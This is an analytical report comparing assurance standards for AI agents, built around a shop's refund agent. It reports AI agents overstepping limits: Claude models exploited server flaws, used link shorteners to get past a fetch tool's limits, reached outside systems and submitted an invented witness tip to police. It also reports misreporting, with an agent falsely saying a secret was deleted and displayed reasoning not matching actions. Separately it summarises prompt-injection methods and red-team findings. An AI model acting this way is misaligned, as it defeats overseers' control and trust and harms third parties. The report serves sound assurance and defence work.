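Most controls come with examples instead of fixed specifications, so companies can meet them in different ways. AIUC lists approved procedures, system configurations, activity logs, demonstrations, test results, repair records and monitoring reports as possible evidence. It wants evidence of both a control's design and whether it works in practice. For the shop's refund ceiling, the code shows that a $100 limit exists and a log entry for a $140 refund blocked by the software shows that the limit works,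 but a policy document that mentions the limit doesn't show either of these things.

### Data and privacy

The main requirement on access is A003. Its core control restricts an agent to data relevant to the task and avoids access that continues afterwards. When a customer complains about a kettle, the refund agent needs to see the kettle order, but not the customer's other orders or anyone else's.

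The assessor could check the database permissions and then ask the agent for another customer's order. It is stronger evidence if the database blocks the request than if the model refuses it, because a better-written attack might get past the model.

Several of the more specific safeguards in A003 are supplemental. One is a unique identity for each agent. If five agents share a login, the payment records can't show which one sent a refund. Others include permissions that last for a single subtask, and segregation of duties, which would stop the agent that issues refunds from changing the account that receives them.

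Access limits don't control what an agent does with data it is allowed to have. Chee describes a case in Canada in which Meta's Muse agent shared a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address and arranged for a buyer to go there without the seller's knowledge. If the agent had a legitimate reason to hold the address, access limits would not have prevented this.

AIUC-1 deals with this kind of leak in A006, which covers personal data in outputs and logs. An assessor would accept as evidence the settings of a filter that blocks or removes personal details, preferably with examples of messages it has stopped. The filter is hard to design because it must let some personal details through, such as the customer's address in a message to a courier.

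The amount of evidence required varies a lot within the domain. Under A004, on trade secrets, the only core control is guidance to users, such as telling staff not to enter proprietary code. Technical detection of proprietary information in outputs is supplemental, so a clear memo to staff might be enough to meet the requirement.

AIUC-1 also requires companies to set and enforce retention periods for customer data, but none of its controls mentions an agent's memory. The Australian Government has a separate statement on memory (AGT.2) that covers what the agent keeps, for how long, where the information came from and how the agency deletes it. In the case of the refund agent that saved a customer's false claim about a higher refund limit, the record of origin would let staff see that the claim came from a customer and remove it.

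### Security

B006 requires safeguards against actions beyond an agent's intended scope and privileges. Its two core controls are technical restrictions on what the agent can reach and monitoring that raises an alert when the agent tries to go further. The shop could set network rules that let the refund agent contact only the order database, the payment system and the email server.

An assessor would accept those rules as evidence of the restriction. To check the monitoring, the assessor could have the agent try to connect to the payroll server and see whether anyone at the shop responds.

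The rules need to cover outside systems as well as the company's own. In one recent incident Chee lists, an experimental OpenAI agent gained access to non-public information in an Australian government system. Protecting only the company's internal servers would not prevent its agent from causing an incident like this.

The supplemental controls in B006 include running the agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on files, network connections and credentials. A company may also use software to check each tool call against its policy before the call runs, or to scan the agent's rules and skill files for planted instructions. These safeguards add little to a refund agent with two tools, but they could matter more than the core controls for a coding agent that runs its own commands. A buyer of such an agent should ask which of them the supplier has.

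B007 requires a company to restrict who can change the system's behaviour, tools or models, and to review those rights at least quarterly. The shop would show the assessor its latest list of employees who can raise the refund ceiling, the date it reviewed the list, and any names it removed.

### Safety

The safety domain mostly concerns what an agent tells people. C010, for example, requires outside experts to test for harmful outputs, including offensive content, high-risk advice, deception and bias. An assessor would accept the test report with records showing the testers' qualifications and independence and what the company did about each finding. Under C002, the company must also run its own tests before deployment, and a designated person must approve the release.

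AIUC-1 lists bias among harmful outputs, but it is weaker on unfair decisions. Suppose the refund agent refuses 20% of valid claims from one district and 10% from another. Every refusal is polite, so a filter for biased statements, which is a core control, wouldn't flag them. Someone has to compare decisions across groups of customers to see the pattern, but AIUC-1 makes monitoring for discriminatory patterns supplemental. The outside testers could submit claims that differ only in the customer's address, but the standard doesn't require them to.

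The Australian Government names fairness in its statement on evaluation (AGT.6), alongside efficiency, performance, safety and robustness, and calls for defined metrics. Emphasizing fairness is sensible for agencies, since many of their agents may deal with people who can't get the service elsewhere.

AIUC goes further in its advice to the FSB than in its own standard, AIUC-1. For important or risky uses, it suggests that a bank's evidence include, where relevant, fairness tests and checks on whether customers can contest a decision and get redress. The closest requirement in AIUC-1 is the optional one on feedback and intervention.

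### Reliability

B006 governs which systems an agent can reach, and D003 governs how it uses the tools it is allowed. D003's core controls restrict and validate tool calls, cap the rate and value of transactions, and monitor and log what the agent does.

Validation means checking the details of a tool call before carrying it out. Before a shop issues a refund, ordinary code can confirm that the order exists and belongs to this customer, that the amount is no more than the price paid, and that the money is going back to the original card. If a planted instruction led the agent to send the money to a different account, the refund would fail the last check.

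The Australian Government's AGT.7 is similar and includes "typed interfaces". A tool with a typed interface accepts only data in a set form, such as an eight-digit order number, so it would reject a sentence of hostile instructions.

For D003, the assessor would want to see the code for these checks, the configured caps and the record of tool calls. The assessor could then compare that record with the shop's bank statement. If a refund on the statement has no matching tool call, the agent or somebody else has another way to send money.

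D004 adds testing by outside experts, who try to make the agent misuse its tools. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, a copy of the entry in AIUC's registry, marks the requirement as mandatory and lists a testing report as the evidence.

The text of D004 requires the company to document test results and track repairs, but it sets no pass mark. If three of the testers' 200 attempts succeed, for example, it doesn't specify whether that is too many. In AIUC's refund example for the FSB, the report records the acceptance criteria. A buyer should look for these criteria and check that the company chose them before it saw the results.

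Testers also have to decide what counts as success. Chee reports that someone in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test that checked only whether the user got a place could have given the agent full marks.

Singapore's starter kit is meant to catch such cases by checking both the outcome and how the agent reached it. Testers look at the tools the agent used, the information it read, the decisions it made and whether it stayed within its permissions. They also check whether the safeguards work as expected. More than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, contributed to the kit. It includes case studies on adapting tests to different systems.

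The rest of the reliability domain deals with invented facts. One core control in D001 is validating sources of information, for instance by requiring citations. The refund agent could link every statement about the refund policy to the relevant clause. An assessor should open some of the links, because a link can lead to a real clause that doesn't support the statement.

### Accountability

Much of the accountability domain consists of documents. A company needs plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and costly hallucinations, a process for checking its model suppliers, and a record of where it processes data. An assessor would accept a breach plan that names the person in charge, explains how to freeze the system and lists whom to notify. Assessors learn little from these documents about how the agent behaves, but without them staff may spend the first hours of an incident working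 out who can switch the agent off.

Several requirements in the domain also call for technical evidence. E009, for example, requires the company to log outside parties' connections to its systems, including who connected, when, for how long and what they opened.

Suppose the courier's software normally reads 300 delivery addresses a day from the shop, and one night it reads 40,000. The core controls ensure that the event is logged. An automatic alert is supplemental, so a shop with only the core controls might not find out until someone reads the log. An assessor would accept the logging settings and some sample entries as evidence, but might also ask who reads the log.

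E015 covers the system's own activity. Its core controls are recording inputs, processing steps and outputs, and storing the logs with suitable retention periods and access restrictions. myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, which reproduces an earlier version of E015, lists the requirement as mandatory for every kind of agent. It gives screenshots of logging code, sample log entries and storage settings as typical evidence.

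A screenshot shows what the settings were on one day. A stronger check would be to trace a refund from three months ago through the logs, from the customer's message to the final email. If part of the trail is missing, the settings were different then or someone has deleted entries.

Protecting logs against deletion is supplemental. A company can use storage that doesn't allow changes, or add a cryptographic fingerprint to each log entry. If each fingerprint also depends on the entry before it, removing an entry breaks the sequence at a point an investigator can find.

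The July text adds another supplemental control: a company may record an agent's whole chain of execution, including the details of tool calls, the work it passes to sub-agents and any human approvals. D003 already makes monitoring of tool calls a core control. But if a sub-agent sends a bad refund, the tool-call record may not show which agent gave it the job or whether a manager approved the payment.

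The domain also includes E016, which covers telling people that they are dealing with an AI. Its core controls include notices in chats and phone calls, machine-readable labels on AI-generated media, disclosure when an agent is acting autonomously, and an answer when someone asks whether they are talking to an AI. The shop could show screenshots of the notices, and the assessor could ask the agent in 20 different ways whether it is an AI.

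### Whether recorded reasoning is evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the sources disagree about how much to rely on it. The Australian Government wants agents to produce "transparent, auditable reasoning logs" to support human review and accountability. The FSB's draft made similar suggestions, including that monitoring should record an agent's reasoning at each autonomous decision.

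AIUC objected to this part of the draft because, as one of the draft's own annexes acknowledges, a model's displayed reasoning may not match the steps it took. Logs of this reasoning can therefore give "false assurance", and storing them can create privacy, security and legal risks. AIUC wants institutions to rely on records of what the agent read, which tools it called and with what results, which permissions it used, what people approved or overrode, and what happened afterwards.

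Suppose the refund agent writes in its log that a refund is due because the customer's photo shows a broken kettle. The tool-call record shows that the agent never opened the photo. The customer may still deserve the refund, but the reason in the log is false, and you can only tell that from the tool-call record.

AIUC has the better argument about what counts as proof. Software outside the model records the tool calls, so the record doesn't depend on what the model says it did. The agent's written reasoning can still help an investigation. If the agent wrote that it was following an instruction in the delivery notes to use a new account, staff would know where to look for the planted instruction.

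In practice, the two positions are closer than they seem. AIUC accepts summaries of reasoning as unverified explanations, and AIUC-1 lists reasoning traces as something a company may log. An Australian agency could keep both kinds of record, but it would have a problem if it kept only the reasoning, or if its reviewers approved actions because the explanation sounded sensible.

### Society, and the main gaps

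The society domain has only two requirements, both on misuse. F001 covers cyberattacks, and F002 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The core evidence is the model developer's test results, so the shop mainly has to obtain them. An assessor should check that the results cover the model version the shop uses. Detecting or monitoring for such misuse is supplemental.

The table compares the three documents. "Not listed" means the topic is missing from Australia's summary of its agent statements or from Chee's description of the kit. Other rules may cover the topic, since Australia's addendum extends a broader technical standard and Singapore's kit accompanies the January framework.

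| Topic | AIUC-1 | Australia's addendum | Singapore's starter kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data and tools | Core | Yes | Yes |
| Unauthorised actions | Core | Yes | Yes |
| Human approval | Supplemental | Yes | Not listed |
| Agent memory | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Testing | Core, including outside tests | Yes, including adversarial tests | Yes, its main purpose |
| Activity logs | Core | Yes, including reasoning | Yes |
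| Fairness | Biased outputs core, patterns supplemental | Yes | Not listed |
| Telling users they are dealing with AI | Core | Not listed | Not listed |
| Catastrophic misuse | Core, using the developer's tests | Not listed | Not listed |
| What it leads to | Certificate for an agent | Guidance for agencies | Guidance for testing |

All three documents cover the agent's access, its unauthorised actions, testing and logs. A company that prepares good evidence for one can probably reuse much of it for the others.

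The gaps are partly due to who each document is written for. A business buying an agent may worry about customers mistaking it for a person, so disclosure belongs in a commercial standard. Catastrophic misuse is largely a matter for the model developer, which may explain why guidance for organisations that deploy or test agents omits it. It is harder to explain why AIUC-1 leaves out memory, especially since AIUC's submission includes memory in the system boundary.

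### AIUC's eight outcomes

AIUC also proposed that the FSB gather its scattered advice on agents into eight outcomes, most of which go beyond the core controls of AIUC-1.

| Proposed outcome | Nearest controls in AIUC-1 |
|---|---|
| A unique identity for each agent, and no more access than its task needs | Limited access is core, and a unique identity is supplemental |
| An approved list of tools and actions, with checks, limits and logs | Core |
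| Safeguards on actions with serious consequences | Caps and monitoring are core, and human approval is supplemental |
| Protection against prompt injection, growing privileges, unsafe delegation and manipulated memory | Restrictions and attack tests are core, delegation safeguards are supplemental, and memory is absent |
| Monitoring of sequences of actions and their consequences | Tool-call monitoring is core, and recording the full chain is supplemental |
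| A tested way for staff to pause or restrict the system | Failure plans give a system freeze as an example, but no control covers testing it |
| Tests before launch and regularly afterwards, including recovery and dealings between agents | Most of the tests are core, but none specifically covers recovery or dealings between agents |
| Execution records good enough for audits and investigations | Basic logs are core, and the full chain is supplemental |

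The mismatch may be reasonable, because AIUC wrote the outcomes for financial institutions, while companies can seek AIUC-1 certification for agents that do much less harm when they fail. But a bank that wants all eight outcomes can't assume that a certified agent meets them. It would have to ask for several supplemental controls by name and arrange some tests of its own.

The stop mechanism would be a good thing to test first. A bank could queue 50 dummy payments, stop the agent and count how many still go through. The Australian Government also covers rollback and secure decommissioning, because a retired agent can leave working access behind. If the bank switched off an agent in March and the agent's payment login still works in June, anyone who finds that login can use it.

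## Whether access or autonomy should decide

An agent can have broad access and little autonomy, or the reverse. An assurance standard therefore has to specify which of the two determines whether an agent is assessed.

The choice affects common products such as email assistants. An email assistant might run only when its user asks, for ten seconds at a time, so a scheme that selects by autonomy could leave it out. A scheme that selects by access would assess it, because it can read the whole inbox and write to anyone.

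### What each kind of access adds

An agent can reveal only the data it can read. If the refund agent's login gives access to 50,000 customer profiles, a leak could affect 50,000 people, compared with one if the login is limited to the order under discussion. Reading data does no harm until the information reaches someone who shouldn't have it, but it also exposes the model to text from anyone who can write a delivery note or a complaint. An assessor therefore needs to know who wrote the material as well as how sensitive it is.

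Tools determine what the agent can change. The harm they add depends on the size of each action, how many actions the agent can take in an hour, and whether staff can undo them. Staff can correct a wrong delivery date in a minute, but they usually can't recover money sent to a thief's account. The agent can also make a wrong payment without an attacker's involvement, by misreading the refund policy.

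External-facing actions, such as emails, purchases and public posts, affect people who never agreed to deal with the agent. A company can correct its own records, but if its agent emails one customer's address to another, it can't undo the disclosure. If the shop lets its agent email customers, it risks this kind of harm, which a refund cap does not limit.

### Private data, hostile text and a way out

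These kinds of access are more dangerous together than apart. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", described the best-known combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025). He warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside together.

In a prompt injection attack, instructions planted in text the agent reads can lead it to look up private information and send it out. This theft requires the agent to have access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send information outside.

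An agent can do harm quickly and with little independence. Suppose a clerk asks the refund agent to summarise one complaint and watches the screen for the 20 seconds it takes. An instruction planted in the complaint makes the agent send some customers' details to an outside website, but the clerk sees only a tidy summary. Most autonomy scales would give this agent a low grade because a person started the task and read the result, even though the data left before the clerk finished reading.

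The channels an agent can use to send data out can also be hard to spot. Willison points out that a tool can leak data if it can make any web request, even one to load an image, and that a link the user clicks can do the same. An assessor who checks only for an email tool could therefore record that the agent has no outside channel when it has several.

Willison lists 17 products in which people found this kind of flaw between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack, Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub's official MCP server. Many were assistants that answered one request at a time. The list shows that the flaw is common in low-autonomy products. It does not show how often criminals have used the flaw, because researchers reported many of the cases. Suppliers fixed nearly all of the flaws quickly, usually by closing the outside channel.

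A supplier can't make that repair when the customer combines the components. A shop might connect an order database from one company, an email reader from another and a web tool from a third. Each could pass an assessment on its own, but the shop would still have all three ingredients in one agent. This is a strong reason to assess access for the whole deployment.

Some suppliers claim their filters catch 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in web security. At that rate, about five of every 100 messages an attacker sends would get through. *The Attacker Moves Second*, one of two works discussed in Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025), reports attacks that got past most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time. Until defences improve a lot, an assessor shouldn't accept a filter as a substitute for removing one of the three ingredients.

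The main weakness of Willison's test is that it covers only data theft. A planted instruction can also make an agent redirect a refund to another account or delete a folder, neither of which leaks data.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more of these cases. It asks whether an agent can do each of three things within one session:

- process untrustworthy inputs
- reach sensitive systems or private data
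- change something or communicate externally

Meta advises developers to allow an agent no more than two of these. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a fresh session partway through, the agent should not run autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

An agent's access therefore determines whether the rule applies, and reducing its autonomy is one way to comply. Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. The developer can let it read only emails from trusted senders, give it no access to real private data, or have the user check each draft to a new recipient before it is sent.

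The refund agent meets all three conditions, because it reads customers' messages, opens their orders and sends money. The shop could remove any one of these conditions, but doing so would have drawbacks.

| What the shop removes | How it might do so | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Customers choose a reason from a menu, and the agent sees no free text | Handling unusual complaints |
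| Private data and sensitive systems | The agent answers general questions about the refund policy | Looking up orders and paying refunds |
| Changes and outside communication | The agent drafts, and a clerk pays and sends | Most of the saving in staff time |

The shop could also keep all three and rely on validation. Ordinary code might confirm that each refund goes to the original card and each email to the address on the order. Meta doesn't specify how good these checks have to be, so two assessors could disagree about whether the shop still needs a manager to approve payments.

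An agent can also move between combinations of these properties during a session. Meta describes one that starts by browsing the internet without private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A list of its permissions would show all three properties. The assessor would have to test that the agent loses its ability to communicate before it opens those systems, and that it can't reverse the change.

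In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's original diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change things as "safe", when this pair can do harm without any private data. For example, if an agent reads public product reviews and updates the shop's website, a planted review could lead it to post a false safety recall. One of the rule's authors accepted the criticism, and Meta changed the diagram. The rule is better understood as a minimum for preventing the worst results of prompt injection.

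Memory causes another problem because the rule applies to each session separately. If the refund agent saves a customer's false claim on Monday and acts on it on Tuesday, Tuesday's session appears to have no untrustworthy inputs. Assessors using the rule should count stored memory as untrustworthy unless the company controls what goes into it.

The rule also treats each property as either present or absent, so a payment tool with a €5 limit counts the same as one with a €5,000 limit. This makes the rule quick to apply, and two assessors should usually agree on the result, but it can't rank the agents it flags. It also doesn't address ordinary mistakes, invented facts or excessive privileges, all of which Meta lists as outside the rule's protection.

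### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents have wide access but show little initiative. They set up six agents on isolated virtual machines with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to tools, memory and messaging. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat server and lasting memory, and could run any command. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail.

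Shapira and colleagues place the agents at level 2 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5. People started most of what the agents did. The software let agents schedule their own work, but they rarely did and tended to ask for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently. Faults in the scheduling software may partly explain this.

The researchers still found at least ten significant security breaches. One person who didn't own the agent invented an urgent problem and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent returned 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine emails. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number but forwarded the whole email containing that number, a bank account number and medical details.

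In a third case, someone asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its local email setup after that person approved the step twice. It reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the email in the online mailbox. The approval gave no protection because the person who gave it had no authority over the agent.

The agents resisted some attacks. They refused to help forge an email's sender or to hand over their configuration files, and one recognised a broadcast message as an attempt to make agents break their rules. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that serious failures exist and did not estimate how often they occur, so the 124 records don't measure the risk for a typical agent. The study also had no comparison group of agents with narrower permissions. Even so, an agent that could open only its correspondent's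 own emails could not have listed those records.

The level 2 grade makes the study look like stronger evidence against autonomy as a test than it is. Nobody had to approve each email or command, so most of this activity belongs in Scope 3 under the AWS questions. If the owner had needed to approve every disclosure to a stranger, they might well have stopped the release of the file of 124 records. The study does show that frequent human involvement offers little safety if the scale doesn't account for which human is involved.

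### Unintended actions on real websites

An agent can also do harm without an attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of actions by Claude models on real systems. Models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that a token or fee was meant to protect, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic found the real-world impact minimal.

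Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A model that could not finish its task looked for a way past the obstacle when it should have stopped.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had the seemingly harmless assignment of inventing and carrying out example tasks on random webpages. The model's instructions prohibited logins, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but did not rule out submitting forms. Claude reached a police page about an unsolved killing and submitted a tip from an invented witness. The witness claimed to have seen someone matching the description, although the page gave no description.

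The model sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic found it in its logs 72 days later, on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of the tip nine days after that, and they said the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for the delay.

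This agent needed no private records, login or payment tool to put false information in a homicide file. An access test based only on confidential data would have missed it. Willison's test and Meta's rule weren't designed for this case either, because nobody had planted an instruction. To cover such agents, a scheme has to treat the ability to submit a form on someone else's website as significant access in itself.

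Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic gives no figure for how many incidents it found or what share of runs they made up. The rate is known for a separate test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and was deliberately given access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), it went outside the test's intended scope and affected real people or organisations. The task involved hacking, and the testers had turned off the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic uses on generally released models, so an office agent's rate could be very different.

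In other cases, the people in charge were wrong about what access the model had. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from other runs with internet access, which included the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million and found no other case as serious. Assessors should therefore test an agent's connections themselves, because even its developer can be wrong about what it can access.

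### The case for autonomy

Supporters of autonomy as the test can accept all this evidence and still object that access describes only what an agent could do. What happens in practice partly depends on whether its actions are delayed, reviewed or reversible. If the shop holds every refund for 24 hours and staff check the list each evening, they can cancel a bad payment before any money leaves. The agent has the same payment tool as one that pays immediately, but it is far less able to cause a loss.

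Supporters of an autonomy test can also object that an access test selects too many systems. Most useful office agents read company files, take in outside text and send information out. If 35 of a company's 40 agents do all three, an access test hardly helps it choose which to assess first. The company would sensibly start with the agents that run all weekend unmonitored.

A capable agent's autonomy may also determine part of its access. A list of permissions describes an agent's access before it starts work, but some of Anthropic's models reached systems and data that they were not supposed to reach. An agent that works for hours without a check has more opportunities to find a way around its limits than one that stops for approval every few minutes.

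This last argument is persuasive, but Anthropic responded by limiting access. It switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It also thinks clearer limits on targets, permitted actions and networks might have prevented some of the failures, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026). Anthropic adds that ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use, so it also relies on training and classifiers, models that screen for bad behaviour.

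Delay and reversal work much better for payments than for information. A bank can sometimes recall a transfer, but there is no way to undo the theft of a customer's address. Review before the agent acts can protect both if the reviewer notices the problem.

Human reviewers may miss most harmful actions. In a controlled study that Willison discusses, they caught 13.6%, while auto mode, the automated approval system in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, caught 89%. The reviewers were 1,053 paid developers who didn't know which behaviour the researchers were testing. Willison agrees that auto mode is safer than constantly asking for approval, but notes that it would still have let through 11% of the harmful actions. The figures concern coding, and a refund manager with two minutes for each case might do better.

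If the same pattern holds elsewhere, some autonomy scales would rate safer agents as riskier. A company that replaces a tired approver with a good automated check moves its agent from Scope 2 to Scope 3 on the AWS matrix, even though the agent may have become safer. Reviewers and automated checks both need testing before either justifies lighter assessment.

Autonomy is therefore more useful for ranking agents than for exempting them from assessment. As the clerk's 20-second task shows, an agent with the dangerous combination of access should be assessed even if its tasks are short. Among the 35 agents that an access test selects, those that act for hours before anyone checks on them should usually be assessed first.

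### Measures that join the two

The exposure indicators in AIUC's submission to the FSB measure both access and autonomy, which avoids having to choose between them. AIUC proposed them mainly to help banks and authorities see risks that many institutions share. The table shows every indicator for a refund agent, with invented figures.

| AIUC's indicator | Example for a refund agent | What it mainly measures |
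|---|---|---|
| Number and type of financial actions | One, a refund to a card | Tools |
| Maximum value and speed of transactions | €100 each, 30 an hour | Tools and their limits |
| Volume and sensitivity of records | 50,000 orders with names and addresses | Data |
| Outside communications and counterparties | Email to any customer | External-facing actions |
| Critical systems, tools and providers it depends on | Payment system, order database, model provider | Dependence |
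| Institutions or business lines that share a component | 200 shops with the same agent | Spread |
| Time to detect, contain, reverse or reconcile errors | Eight hours to detect | Oversight |

None of the indicators is a level of autonomy. Autonomy mainly affects the last row, because the less often a person checks on an agent, the longer a mistake can continue. Assessors can test a claim about detection time by causing a harmless error and seeing when somebody notices, whereas they may disagree about whether an agent is "supervised". AIUC also wants incident records to include the time to detection, which would show whether the claim remains true after launch.

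AIUC deliberately avoids combining the indicators into one universal score, which could rate a slow agent with access to medical records the same as a fast one with access to petty cash. But without a single score, a scheme still needs a rule for which values bring an agent into scope. In the same submission, AIUC suggests that a bank consider an outside assessor when a system has "substantial autonomy or authority". Because of the "or", an agent with a lot of authority can qualify even if a person carefully checks its actions before approving them.

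*Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), a version 0.1 draft from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), relies almost entirely on access. It covers tests of products that claim to protect agents, such as a filter that blocks suspicious tool calls, and does not certify the agents themselves.

AMTSO defines an agentic system by what a model can do, such as use tools, retrieve data, open files, write to memory or take other actions for a user. The definition has no minimum level of autonomy. Testers classify each attack by the capability it requires, choosing from retrieval, memory, databases, files, networks, command shells, identity, messaging, payments or no tools. A certification scheme could use the same list. For the refund agent, an assessor would select retrieval, database access, messaging and payments, then choose tests for each.

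The draft also has testers follow an attack from the first message to the final effect. A product gets credit for stopping the harm at any point, so one that misses a planted instruction can still succeed by blocking the resulting payment. Testers first confirm that the attack works when the product is off. They separately record cases where the model itself refused, and if results vary, they repeat the run and report the spread. These practices would improve tests of agents too, because a refund agent's resistance to 50 attacks shows very little if those attacks never worked on anything.

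However, a list of capabilities doesn't show how much an agent can do with them. A payment tool with a cap of €100 and one with no cap both get a tick under payments. AMTSO asks testers to rate each attack's severity and publish their criteria, but it doesn't set the criteria.

### One refund agent under each approach

A worked example with illustrative figures shows what each approach would reveal. A shop's refund agent reads orders, pays refunds of up to €100 without approval and emails customers. It can pay 30 refunds an hour, and the shop needs eight hours to detect a fault.

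At worst, every refund in those eight hours is wrong and at the €100 cap. At 30 refunds an hour, the agent pays 240 refunds, a total of €24,000. The next table gives the worst case under different settings.

| Setting | Calculation | Wrongly paid |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 30 × 8 × €100 | €24,000 |
| Cap of €40 | 30 × 8 × €40 | €9,600 |
| Detection after one hour | 30 × 1 × €100 | €3,000 |
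| Cap of €40 and detection after one hour | 30 × 1 × €40 | €1,200 |
| Approval of every refund, with 90% of wrong ones rejected | €24,000 × 0.10 | €2,400 |
| Approval of every refund, with 13.6% of wrong ones rejected | €24,000 × 0.864 | €20,736 |

The first four results are upper limits, as long as the code enforces the cap and the rate. The two results for approval are expected losses, because a manager who approves every refund would still let out the full €24,000. The last row uses the figure from the coding study to show how little a weak approver might help. The limit in the fourth row is lower than the expected loss with even a careful approver, and it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of individual refunds.

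When approval is required only above a certain amount, the agent can still make payments up to that amount alone. If refunds over €50 need a manager's approval, the agent can still pay 240 wrong refunds of €50, or €12,000 in total, plus any larger ones the manager approves by mistake.

The approaches to scope respond differently to these changes. The last two rows show the different ways the EU AI Act and the FSB select systems by use and consequence.

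| Approach | Does the agent come into scope? | Effect of a €40 cap | Effect of approval for every refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify the organisation | Yes, if the company's scope includes it, though the auditor may not sample it | Depends on the company's own risk criteria | Depends on the company's own risk criteria |
| Certify a named deployment | Yes, if the company puts it forward | The assessor checks the new cap | The assessor can check the approval step if the company selects that control |
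| Grade by autonomy (AWS) | Yes, in Scope 3 | None | The agent moves to Scope 2 |
| Select by use (EU AI Act) | Not as a high-risk system | None | None |
| Select by materiality and risk (FSB) | Yes, with a rating that the institution sets | Lower residual risk | Lower residual risk if the approver is effective |

On the autonomy scale, cutting the possible loss from €24,000 to €9,600 doesn't change the grade, but adding an approver who catches almost nothing lowers it. Neither change affects whether the agent's use is on the EU AI Act's list. That is reasonable for a law concerned with decisions about people's lives, but of little help to a shop concerned about financial losses. An assessor of the named deployment is in the best position to calculate the possible loss, because the cap and rate are part of the configuration, but still has to ask for the detection time, which isn't in the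 agent's settings.

The sum leaves out several factors. If staff take another half hour to switch the agent off after detecting a fault, 15 more refunds raise the limit by €1,500. The shop might reduce its loss by recovering some of the money. Customers whose valid claims the agent refuses also lose money, which the total doesn't include. If one faulty update affects 200 shops running the same agent, the limit across the group is €4.8 million.

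The biggest omission is customer data. Suppose a planted instruction makes the agent open 500 orders an hour and email the details to a stranger. After eight hours, the stranger has the names and addresses of up to 4,000 customers. Neither a €40 cap nor a manager who approves every refund but never sees the emails would reduce that number. Detection after one hour would reduce it to 500. If the database opened only the order that each customer was asking about, and the agent handled 30 customers an hour, the stranger could get at most 240 customers' details in eight hours.

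## Who should draw the boundary

The stolen customer details in that example affect an assessment only if the assessor knows that the refund agent can send email and search the whole database. If the supplier describes the agent as a payment tool without mentioning these abilities, the assessor could calculate the €24,000 correctly and miss the larger danger. Whoever draws the boundary therefore strongly influences what a certificate is worth.

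### Zeltser's objection and AIUC's answers

Under AIUC-1, the supplier draws much of the boundary. Lenny Zeltser objects in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent". The supplier decides what counts as an agent and which one to certify, and has similar freedom over tools, data flows and deployment context. A supplier might leave out an email tool because engineers added it last week or because it would fail the tests, and the certificate would look the same in both cases.

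AIUC described the scope of AIUC-1 more fully in its July 2026 submission to the FSB. It said the standard applies to "identified agentic systems", proposed definitions of an agent and an agentic system, and listed the parts a boundary may include. A supplier that accepts this description can hardly present a model alone as the whole system.

That answers only part of the objection. AIUC wrote the definitions for the FSB's glossary, so they constrain suppliers only if AIUC also enforces them in its own scheme. The words "may include" allow the argument that a particular tool is irrelevant. A definition also cannot determine which of a company's forty agents it should submit.

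AIUC's advice to banks has a similar gap. The team that owns a deployment sets out the boundary, and a separate team challenges the risk rating, the control design and the test plan. AIUC doesn't list the boundary among the things to challenge, although a good test plan is of little use if it covers the wrong system.

Suppliers need some discretion, because they know what they built and may have good reasons to certify one agent before the rest. Discretion becomes a problem when they leave something out without saying so. A scheme could put everything the agent can reach in production inside the boundary, except for exclusions that the supplier names and explains and the assessor agrees to. The assessor could then check what the agent's login can open in the email, payment and database systems against the scoping document.

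### Who does what in AIUC-1

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write and update the standard | AIUC, with outside contributors |
| Accredit the auditors | AIUC |
| Choose the agent and the auditor | The supplier |
| Find gaps and help close them | AIUC |
| Run the technical tests | AIUC |
| Audit the controls | The auditor |
| Review the material and issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Sell related insurance | AIUC, with insurance partners |

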